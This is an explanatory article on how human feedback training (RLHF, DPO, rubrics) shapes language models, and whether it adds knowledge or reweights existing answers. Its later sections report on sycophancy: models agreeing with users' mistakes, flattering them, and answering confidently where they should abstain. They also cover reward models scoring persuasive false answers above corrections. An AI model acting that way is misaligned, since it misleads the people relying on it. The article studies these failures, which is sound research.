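# What human feedback training can and cannot teach language models about the world

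## How does human feedback enter the training of a language model?

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which their developers train in stages. The first and largest stage, pretraining, uses an enormous body of existing text. Later stages use written examples of good answers, and then judgements of the model's own answers. These judgements may come from a paid rater who prefers one answer to another, a user who clicks a thumbs-up, or a program that marks a solution right or wrong. Human feedback training adjusts a model so that its answers score higher by people's judgements. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). How much a model can learn about the world this way depends on who judges the answers, what they can see,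 and how training turns their judgements into changes in the model.

### Pretraining and written examples

In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts that model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens. Because grammar, facts, common errors and habits of argument all help to predict text, a model picks up a good deal of each.

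A model that has been pretrained but has not yet received human feedback is called a base model. It continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows this with GPT-3, which OpenAI had pretrained two years earlier. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 returned three more story assignments, a plausible continuation if the prompt came from a page of writing exercises.

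Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting whatever people wrote, including their errors. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. According to the paper, a good model should be aware of the misconception but should certainly not assert it in half of its answers. Something other than pretraining therefore has to select which part of that material the model uses when someone asks it a question.

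Developers usually begin that selection with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written example answers. It is still trained to predict the next token, but the text now consists of prompts paired with good responses. For InstructGPT, the family of models that Ouyang and colleagues built from GPT-3, this stage used about 13,000 prompts, and contractors wrote the answers. Writing good answers is slow. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one from scratch, and the next stage makes use of this difference.

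### What a judgement records

Suppose a user tells a language model that water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain than at the coast, and asks whether that is right. It is actually the reverse, because air pressure falls with height and water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure is lower. Water boils at about 90 °C at 3,000 metres and at 100 °C at sea level. The model can agree with the user or correct him.

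One way to give feedback is a preference rating, a judgement that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. The rater is usually a paid worker, though chatbot companies sometimes show ordinary users two answers side by side and ask which they prefer. The rater sees little besides the prompt and the answers. If one answer agrees with a user's mistake about physics and the other corrects it, a rater who knows the physics will probably choose the correction. A rater who shares the mistake may choose the agreement, and so may one who is in a hurry and likes its tone. Some interfaces ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert notes that training typically uses only which answer was preferred. The reason for the choice is also lost. If both answers agree with the user's mistake, one of them is still chosen, perhaps because it is clearer. Lambert notes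 more generally that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down marks a single answer as good or bad. The person giving it is often the user, who sees only that answer and can't compare it with an alternative. For example, a user who believes that water boils at a higher temperature on mountains might give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with him, which records that he was satisfied. He knows his own purpose better than any hired rater does, so his click is good evidence of whether the answer met his need. But it is weak evidence about boiling points, because he asked the question to find out whether he was right.

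A thermometer in a kettle boiling high on the mountain would read about 90 °C, whatever the user, the rater or the model's developer believes. An automatic check can also mark responses right or wrong, using a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. If the answer key contains the thermometer's reading, the program can fail every response that puts the boiling point above 100 °C. But the program doesn't measure the temperature itself. It relies on whatever someone entered in the key, and it needs an answer in a form it can compare. It would also pass a rude or muddled correction as readily as a kind and clear one, unless someone added a check for that.

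### InstructGPT: from comparisons to a score

Explanations of RLHF usually start with the three-step procedure used to train InstructGPT, an older system. First, contractors write example answers, and the developers fine-tune the base model on them. Next, contractors rank answers from the fine-tuned model, and the developers train a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, the developers train the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

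Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, whom they call labelers, through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The prompts came mainly from customers trying out earlier versions of the models on OpenAI's website. Nearly half asked for a piece of writing, and only about 15 per cent were questions with an answer to find, so a large share of the ratings had little to do with facts about the world. Labelers had to guess what a prompt's writer wanted from its text, without seeing where or how the answer would be used.

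The feedback also depended on the labelers' instructions. The researchers told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when rating answers for training. For the final evaluation, they reversed that order because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about.

A labeler ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers produces six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine produces 36, so there were roughly ten times as many comparisons as prompts. Because of the cost, most comparisons were judged by only one labeler each. Where the researchers measured agreement, two labelers made the same choice about 73 per cent of the time.

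The developers then trained a reward model on human ratings to predict which answers people will prefer. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a language model with 6 billion parameters by replacing its last layer, which produces words, with one that produces the score.

Comparisons contain no scores, so the fitting needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write r(a) and r(b) for the scores of answers a and b. Then

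P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

In the mountain example, suppose the agreeing answer scores 1.5 and the correction scores 0.5. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that the agreeing answer wins 73 per cent of comparisons. Equal scores would give 50 per cent, and a difference of 3 would give 95 per cent.

Fitting the reward model runs the same calculation backwards, from labelers' choices to scores. For each comparison in the data, the procedure computes the probability that the current scores give to the labeler's choice, and adjusts the reward model to raise it. It does this by minimising the average negative logarithm of that probability over all comparisons. The difference between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a labeler prefers one to the other, so if 73 in 100 labelers prefer the agreeing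 answer, the best-fitting difference is about 1. In practice, the data rarely include many judgments of the same pair, so the reward model has to generalise from single judgments on many similar prompts.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would fit the votes exactly as well as 1.5 and 0.5, so Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. This scale has no zero above which an answer counts as true. InstructGPT's developers set a zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged 0.

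In a test that split the labelers into groups and left one group out of training, reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose ratings they had trained on 72 per cent of the time, and those of labelers in the left-out group 70 per cent of the time. That is close to the rate at which one labeler agreed with another. The reward models had therefore learned something that the labelers had in common, and could stand in for any one of them about as well as another labeler could.

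### Training against the score

In the last step, the language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. InstructGPT produced 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts in this step, and the reward model scored them in place of human labelers.

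Training for the score alone would be risky. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it has seen ratings of, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, and a language model free to wander could collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from. Write p_old(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to answer y, and p_new(y) for its probability under the model in training. Training seeks to maximise the average, over the answers that the new model gives, of

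r(y) − (1/β) × log( p_new(y) / p_old(y) )

The logarithm is large when the new model gives an answer much more often than the old one did. The number β (beta) sets the optimisation pressure, which is how far training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers and away from where it began. The penalty has a weight of 1/β, so a larger β weakens it. Many papers, including those on InstructGPT and direct preference optimisation, instead use β for the penalty weight itself. InstructGPT's penalty weight of 0.02 corresponds to a β of 50 here.

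The best possible solution to this problem has a simple form, and a short argument leads to it. At the optimum, nobody could improve the total by moving a little probability from one answer to another. Adding probability to answer y gains its score, and costs an amount that grows with log(p_new(y)/p_old(y)), divided by β. For the gains to balance across all answers, that logarithm must equal β times the score, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Hence

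p_new(y) is proportional to p_old(y) × exp(β × r(y))

The new probability is the old one reweighted by the score. Suppose the starting model corrects the user about the mountain 60 per cent of the time and agrees with him 40 per cent of the time, and that agreement scores 1 higher, as above. With β at 1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, and the model agrees 64 per cent of the time. With β at 3, the factor is about 20 and the model agrees 93 per cent of the time. If the raters had favoured the correction by the same margin, a β of 3 would have raised the share of corrections from 60 to 97 per cent. The calculation is the same in both cases and does not use the boiling point of water.

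Real training only approximates this solution because it runs for a limited number of steps and adjusts all answers through one shared set of parameters. InstructGPT also differed in detail, since its penalty measured distance from the model after supervised fine-tuning rather than from the raw base model. Its developers also mixed ordinary pretraining text into this last step because the model otherwise got worse at several standard tests of reading and translation.

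Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 per cent of comparisons. They preferred even the version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. The InstructGPT models also did better on tests of truthfulness, by amounts that varied with the test. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

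Later methods shorten the procedure. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. In the ideal solution, each answer's score is tied to the ratio of its new probability to its old one, so Rafailov and colleagues replaced the score in the Bradley-Terry formula with that ratio and fitted the language model directly to the comparisons. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs neither a reward model nor pairs of answers. It learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, for example by a thumbs-up, and it matched or beat DPO in experiments on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. That result is a good reason not to treat comparisons as indispensable, although it concerns the performance of the finished models and does not show whether the people who supplied the labels were right.

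### How developers combine feedback now

The stages still come in the same order, but a mixture of signals has replaced the single reward model fitted to hired raters' rankings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company then updated the model behind ChatGPT. It started from a pretrained base model, fine-tuned it on ideal responses written by people or existing models, and then ran reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. These covered whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked them. The relative weights of the signals affect the result. In April 2025 the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as another signal, in an update that it withdrew within days.

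More recent documents describe the same elements in less detail. In the system card released with GPT-5.5 (April 2026), OpenAI lists material from users and human trainers among the training data and states that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to think before they answer. For Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic names both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model does the judging. For Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic described the aim of this later training as behaviour that fits Claude's constitution, the company's statement of the values the model should have. The company still engaged workers for "preference selection", and its summary of the training data mentions preference data used during reinforcement learning.

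Much of the recent growth is in methods that fall between human ratings and automatic checks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rewards based on rubrics, which divide the quality of an answer into explicit criteria. A language model judges each criterion, and the results add up to a score. For the mountain question, one criterion might be that the answer gives a lower boiling point at high altitude. The score then reflects that fact without anyone measuring the boiling point, provided that whoever wrote the criterion had the fact right and the judging model applies it properly. The paper warns that the method depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

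Developers mix sources of reward because each has drawbacks. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), reward models built on preferences work for almost any task but can be opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but need outcomes that a program can verify. The paper cites recent technical reports, including those from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as signs that large-scale training now uses rubrics, judgements that a model writes out, and programmed checks. Lambert says that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with all of its human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

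## Does feedback add knowledge or change how existing knowledge is used?

A rater who prefers the correct answer about the mountain only picks between two answers the model has already written, and doesn't tell it the boiling point. So human feedback training might mostly change which answers a model gives, and add little to what it could already answer. Measuring the information in a rating gives a first estimate of how much new knowledge ratings could supply.

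### How much information a rating carries

One bit of information settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. A preference rating has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit. It carries less if the rater is sometimes wrong. Suppose that either answer was equally likely to be the better one, and that raters pick the better one 75 per cent of the time. After the rating, the remaining uncertainty is

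−0.75 × log₂(0.75) − 0.25 × log₂(0.25) = 0.311 + 0.5 = 0.811 bits

The rating has removed 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits of uncertainty. A rater who was right 90 per cent of the time would remove 0.53 bits, and one who guessed at random would remove none.

Text carries far more information than ratings do. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter, since a reader can often guess what comes next. A 500-word page has about 3,000 characters, so it holds about 3,000 bits, as much as 16,000 ratings at 0.19 bits each. The comparison is rough because much of the information in a page concerns wording rather than facts, but the gap would still be wide after a large correction for this.

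The same calculation limits how much information InstructGPT's labelers could have given its reward model. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking of nine carries at most 18.5 bits. Even if all of the roughly 33,000 prompts had come with nine answers and a perfect ranking, the total would be about 610,000 bits (76 kilobytes), or around 200 pages of text.

Written feedback carries more information than a rating. A rater might write, "Water boils at about 90 °C at 3,000 metres because the air pressure is lower." That note has about 75 characters, so it carries as much information as some 400 ratings. It also identifies the mistake, which a rating does not. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) describes a rating as a weak signal because the model writes a long sequence of tokens and receives one score at the end. The training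 algorithm then has to work out which parts of the answer led to that score.

A few bits of information from feedback can change a model a great deal if they select between things it already does. For example, GPT-3 could respond to a question by answering it or by adding more questions. Changing that one choice changes the model's behavior on almost every prompt.

Ratings can also convey a new fact, but slowly. Suppose a model has to date an event and finds 1,000 years equally likely. Ten perfect yes-or-no answers could identify the right year, since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. At 0.19 bits per rating, it would take at least 53 ratings. In practice it would take more, because raters can't choose the most useful question and can only compare the answers the model happened to write.

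### What reweighting can and cannot do

The ideal solution of the training objective, which multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its score, leads to a similar conclusion. If the old probability is zero, the product is zero, whatever the score. On this argument, human feedback training can only redistribute probability among answers that the model could already give. (Supervised fine-tuning may have introduced some of those answers before any rating arrives.)

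Taken literally, though, the argument rules out almost nothing. Language models normally give every possible next token some probability, so almost no answer starts at exactly zero. For an answer that starts at one in a million to become as likely as all other answers combined, its odds must rise a millionfold. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so β times the answer's advantage in score must reach 13.8. With InstructGPT's β of 50, an advantage of 0.28 is enough.

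Sampling prevents this in practice. InstructGPT generated only about eight answers to each prompt during reinforcement learning, so an answer with a starting probability of one in a thousand had less than a 1 per cent chance of appearing. The reward model never scores an answer that doesn't appear, however good it is.

The formula also treats each answer separately, whereas real training adjusts parameters that all answers share. Feedback on one prompt can therefore change the answers to prompts nobody rated. More than 96 per cent of InstructGPT's data was in English, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the model could sometimes follow instructions in other languages. These changes can also make answers worse. On SQuAD, a reading test scored out of 100, the full-sized GPT-3 scored 64 without worked examples, and the version with human feedback training scored 44. Mixing pretraining text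 into the training raised the score to 60.

Developers can also repeat the procedure, collecting ratings of the improved model's answers and training it again. With a β of 3 and a score advantage of 1, each round multiplies an answer's odds by about 20. An answer that begins at one in a million would reach about 1 in 120 after three rounds, 14 per cent after four and 77 per cent after five. In theory, a single round with a β of 15 gives the same result as the five rounds. With repeated rounds, however, the model writes the answer often enough after the first few for someone to rate it, provided that training on similar answers has raised its probability enough.

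One way to test the reweighting argument is to sample many answers to each question from the model before and after training, and score only the best. If training only changed how likely the model is to give answers it could already give, the gap in scores should close as the number of samples grows. *Mask-DPO* (2025) cites a result from mathematical reasoning in which the scores did converge. However, a program can check answers in mathematics, and whether training on such checks creates new abilities is a separate dispute.

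### InstructGPT and GPT-4 before and after feedback

From the start, OpenAI saw feedback as mainly bringing out what a model has already learned. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, describes the process as one that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach by writing a better prompt. It attributes this to how little computing power and data the procedure used compared with pretraining.

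The results on truthfulness fit that view, with some complications. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Ouyang and colleagues counted how many answers were true, and how many were both true and informative, since "I have no comment" is never false. They also tried adding an instruction to beware of common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. For the models with 175 billion parameters, the percentages were:

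| Model | True | True and informative | True, with the instruction | True and informative, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28 | 25 | 44 | 24 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 52 | 27 | 85 | 21 |
| InstructGPT | 71 | 69 | 61 | 32 |

The instruction made GPT-3 more truthful only by making it decline more often, since the share of true and informative answers did not rise. Training it to imitate the contractors' written answers had much the same effect. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, raised the share of true and informative answers from 27 to 69 per cent without the added instruction. The labelers rated answers to customers' prompts and are unlikely to have seen more than a few of the 817 myths, so GPT-3 had probably learned most of the correct answers in pretraining, along with the myths.

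These figures are an imperfect measure of stored knowledge. The score depends heavily on the prompt, since InstructGPT's share of true and informative answers fell by more than half when the researchers added the instruction. Other language models graded the answers for the table. When humans judged answers on the same test, the paper reports "small but significant" gains, though the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

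On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text in the prompt, InstructGPT also made up facts in 21 per cent of answers, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. This is weak evidence about whether feedback added knowledge of the world, because a model can improve at such tasks by keeping more closely to the text, without learning any new facts.

Feedback can change how a model uses existing knowledge, as an example from Ouyang and colleagues illustrates. They asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3's answer was that the pumpkin is a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in. InstructGPT's answer began with the claim that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, listed several factors, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might be obliterated. The researchers suspect that such hedging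 arose partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. The ratings had taught the model a way of answering, which it applied even when the answer was obvious.

GPT-4 allowed a more direct comparison, because OpenAI gave the model the same exams before and after RLHF. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the average score on multiple-choice questions was 73.7 per cent for the base model and 74.0 per cent after RLHF, with scores rising on some exams and falling on others. The report concludes that the model's ability in exams came mainly from pretraining. On TruthfulQA, however, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and RLHF greatly improved its score. For example, after RLHF, GPT-4 no longer chose the saying "you can't teach an old dog new tricks" as an answer.

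RLHF left GPT-4's subject knowledge roughly unchanged but made the model much less likely to repeat popular errors, as one would expect if it mainly changed which answers the model gave. GPT-4 also generally lacked knowledge of events after September 2021, when the vast majority of its pretraining text ended, although the later training data included a little recent material. This evidence is limited because average scores can stay the same while a model gains some facts and loses others, and OpenAI had not checked whether TruthfulQA questions had slipped into the RLHF data.

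### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues generalized this view in a paper called *LIMA*. According to their superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. They fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without preference ratings. Human judges found its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 per cent of comparisons.

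A version of the claim has become standard teaching. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, says that models learn about the world in pretraining and learn the question-and-answer format in instruction fine-tuning. In its example, a finished model receives the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". A base model would continue the sentence, but the finished model writes a complete reply about George W. Bush. Both models use a fact that appeared often in the pretraining text.

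*LIMA* is good evidence that a model needs very few examples to start answering like an assistant. It is weaker evidence that further training adds nothing else, because human judges comparing two answers respond to style as well as substance. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra et al., 2024) used objective test scores instead. It found that a handful of examples was enough to teach the style, but scores in mathematics and multi-step reasoning kept rising as more were added. It also reported that suitable training made models better at using facts that were new to them. These experiments used worked examples, which carry far more information than ratings, so they are stronger evidence against the broad hypothesis than against the narrower claim about feedback.

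### Looking inside the models

Test scores measure only a model's answers. Since 2025, several groups have compared the internals of base and finished models. They usually study post-training as a whole, meaning everything developers do to a model after pretraining, so they seldom isolate the effect of ratings.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for where a model stores facts. They gave it a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded its internal state at every layer and token. Then they gave it a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one piece of its internal state at a time with the matching piece from the true statement. If a replacement shifted the model's answer from false towards true, that location evidently held knowledge the answer depended on. They repeated this over many pairs to map where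 the model stores such facts.

For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the maps before and after post-training were almost identical, with correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 on seven sets of statements, one of which the researchers had drawn from fine-tuning data. The researchers also moved pieces of internal state between the base and post-trained models. This nearly always worked from the base model to the post-trained one but often failed in the other direction. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones.

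The method locates facts that a model already gets right, so it can't count facts that the finished model has and the base model lacks. The statements were also simple ones, about cities, the sizes of numbers and Spanish words. But the same study found that in both models, the internal states for true and false statements differ along a consistent direction. This direction was very similar before and after post-training, while the corresponding direction for refusing harmful requests changed much more.

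*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines what happens inside a model when the prompt asserts a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, a case closer to that of the user on the mountain. The researchers had to phrase the wrong answer as a bare statement of fact, because a base model has no settled convention that "I" means the user and "you" means the model. They found that the base model already had the mechanism of agreement. Post-training left the parts that retrieve the correct answer "essentially untouched" and strengthened the parts that carry the stated opinion. So a model may agree with the user about the boiling point even though it still retrieves the right figure.

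Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, offers a way to separate gaining knowledge from changing how existing knowledge is used. It measures separately how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart and where they draw the line between them. *Represented but misread* (2026) applies it to language models that have to decide whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and argues that post-training changes how models use the information they represent. Changing the prompt alone can also move the line. When the stated share of one kind of text was raised from 20 to 80 per cent, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3 8B model shifted its line by 1.73 units, while its ability to tell the texts apart changed by only 0.04.

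Some evidence suggests that feedback training changes more than a model's general habit of answering. *Mask-DPO* trained models to prefer factual statements, using some topics close to those in the test and others further away. Training on the closer topics gave better factual scores under every measure of closeness the researchers used. If the training had taught only a general preference for accuracy, the choice of topic should have mattered little. Some of the change therefore appears tied to particular areas of knowledge, though the training may have made existing facts easier to retrieve rather than adding new ones.

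### Imitating answers and learning to abstain

If feedback mainly changes how a model uses its knowledge, it might usefully teach the model not to answer beyond what it knows. John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's developers, argued in a talk that a model can learn this from having its answers scored but not from imitating answers. Goldberg set out the argument at length in April 2023.

When a model has to answer a question from its own knowledge, rather than summarise a given text or write a story, the effect of supervised fine-tuning on a written answer depends on whether the model already has the fact. If it does, training strengthens the link between the question and that fact. If it doesn't, training still pushes it to produce the answer. Memorising that one answer would do no harm, but developers want a model to generalise from its examples, and a model that generalises from this one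 learns to answer confidently without the knowledge to support it. The people writing the examples can't avoid such cases, because they don't know which facts the model has.

When training scores the model's own answers, some guesses will be right and score well, but most invented answers will be wrong, so over time the model does better by relying on what it knows or by abstaining. Goldberg suggests a high score for a correct answer, a much lower one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for an error. If these scores are 1, 0 and −3, an answer with a probability p of being right scores p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, on average. This is higher than the 0 for abstaining only when p is above 0.75, so the model does best by answering above that threshold and abstaining below it. Imitation has no such threshold because it rewards every copied answer equally.

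Goldberg also makes the more general point, from learning theory, that a teacher who only gives examples can mislead a learner by omitting the important ones, even without saying anything false. If the learner can propose its own guesses, a truthful teacher has to reveal when one is wrong. He also argues that developers who train a model on ChatGPT's answers would teach it to assert things it hasn't learned, and sometimes to abstain from questions it could answer, because the two models contain different knowledge.

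One good objection from readers of Goldberg's note was that fine-tuning usually adjusts all of a model's parameters, as pretraining does, so training on a correct answer should teach the fact itself. It is hard to see why that would encourage guessing.

Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They sorted factual questions by how reliably a model could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than facts that matched its existing knowledge. As it learned them, it made more errors on other questions it could previously answer. So fine-tuning can add facts, as the readers supposed, but it can also cause the errors that Schulman and Goldberg predicted. Stopping training early avoided most of these errors, because the model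 had not yet fitted the unknown examples. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) likewise found that training on new knowledge or unfamiliar text can encourage a model to make things up, and that the usual combination of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning often produces more false statements.

The other objection came from InstructGPT's own results. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* combines models of all sizes and reports that imitation alone cut the rate of made-up facts from 41 per cent in GPT-3 to 8 per cent, but that the rate was 17 per cent in InstructGPT, which added reinforcement learning. Those figures come from tasks that supply a text to work from, however, and Schulman's argument is about questions without one. TruthfulQA is a closer test, and its results are mixed. Imitation made the full-sized model more truthful, which doesn't fit the claim that imitation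 teaches a model to lie, but the gain came largely from uninformative answers. Only reinforcement learning produced many answers that were both true and informative.

The reweighting argument also implies a limit on scoring. A model that never writes "I don't know" never receives a score for it, so scoring can't make that answer more common. Goldberg proposes starting with some written examples of abstaining, then using scores to adjust how often the model abstains. He admits that the model may then abstain too much, and that the right balance of scores is hard to find.

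The argument also depends on a scorer who can recognise an invented answer. In practice, post-training doesn't reliably stop models from guessing. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that finished models make many more high-confidence errors on factual questions than their base models. A reward model trained on human ratings will penalise a wrong answer about boiling points if the raters knew it was wrong. If they didn't, a confident invented answer may score higher than "I don't know", and training will then teach the model to guess instead of abstaining.

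## Why do ratings favour pleasing answers over correct ones?

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Human feedback training can cause it only if raters at least sometimes score sycophantic answers above honest ones. Training must then turn that preference into a change in what the model writes. A slight bias among raters can change the model a lot or hardly at all, so the two steps need separate evidence.

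### What raters overlook

Checking a fact takes more effort than noticing that an answer is missing or rude. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how this affects ratings. One group of crowdworkers read 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models, and gave each an overall mark from 1 to 5. Another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall mark. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and details that misrepresented the text in the prompt lowered it much less.

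The crowdworkers checking for errors also had trouble judging facts. Some of the texts were decoys that a model had written for a different prompt. Their statements were irrelevant but no less likely to be true, yet the crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them than in the other texts. The researchers suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer and let it influence how they judge everything else about it.

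In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make the models write either cautiously or assertively. They checked a sample of 300 texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers than for cautious ones. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, whereas the researchers found fewer. The researchers acknowledge that their own annotations are not unbiased, but only a large bias would reverse that pattern.

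Overall marks rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68. Assertiveness may raise marks, but better answers may also sound more assured. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, a model trained with a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received the same marks. They call this finding preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways, so it doesn't establish whether feedback training makes wrong answers harder for raters to catch.

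### What preference data reward

An assertive tone can raise the rating of any claim, true or false, while agreement with the user favours the user's own claim. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this effect of agreement in HH-RLHF, a public set of preference ratings that Anthropic collected. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A formula based on these features predicted 71.3 per cent of the raters' choices in data held back for testing, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same ratings.

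Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. A truthful answer agrees with the user when the user is right, so these two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong.

The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and prepared three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the mistake. Each persuasive answer was the one that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive answer above the bare correction for 95 per cent of the misconceptions. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions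 the persuasive answer still won 45 per cent of the time.

Crowdworkers without internet access compared the explained corrections with the sycophantic answers. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were also independent judges who had not stated the mistaken belief themselves. The test was severe because the sycophantic answers, unlike ordinary ones, had been selected from thousands of attempts for their persuasiveness. Still, the results suggest that an answer to the user who asks about boiling on a mountain should mention air pressure, since raters might prefer a fluent but false answer to a bare "No, it's lower".

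Raters also often have good reason to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated cases where the user's claim deserved agreement from cases where it needed correction. They analysed HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers to their own messages, and Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user, and its grades matched the majority of human labels in 92 per cent of the 299 examples checked.

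The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one. A positive number means that raters chose the more agreeable answer more often.

| Ratings | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
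| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the most common result was a tie, with both answers equally agreeable. The lean towards agreement was also often largest where agreement was appropriate. That counts against the simple explanation that raters generally like flattery. But when someone had described a moral or personal situation wrongly, Chatbot Arena's voters leaned heavily towards agreement, whereas Community Alignment's raters leaned slightly away from it. The raters, prompts and instructions all differed between the collections, so it isn't clear which caused the difference.

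If most users' claims are valid, raters will mostly have good reason to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on those ratings may still learn to associate agreement in general with reward, and so agree with users who are mistaken.

### When users rate advice about themselves

A user who describes a quarrel with his sister has a personal stake in the answer, unlike a hired rater judging whether water boils at 90 °C or 100 °C. The user's thumbs-up may become training data.

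In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 families. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. The models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average.

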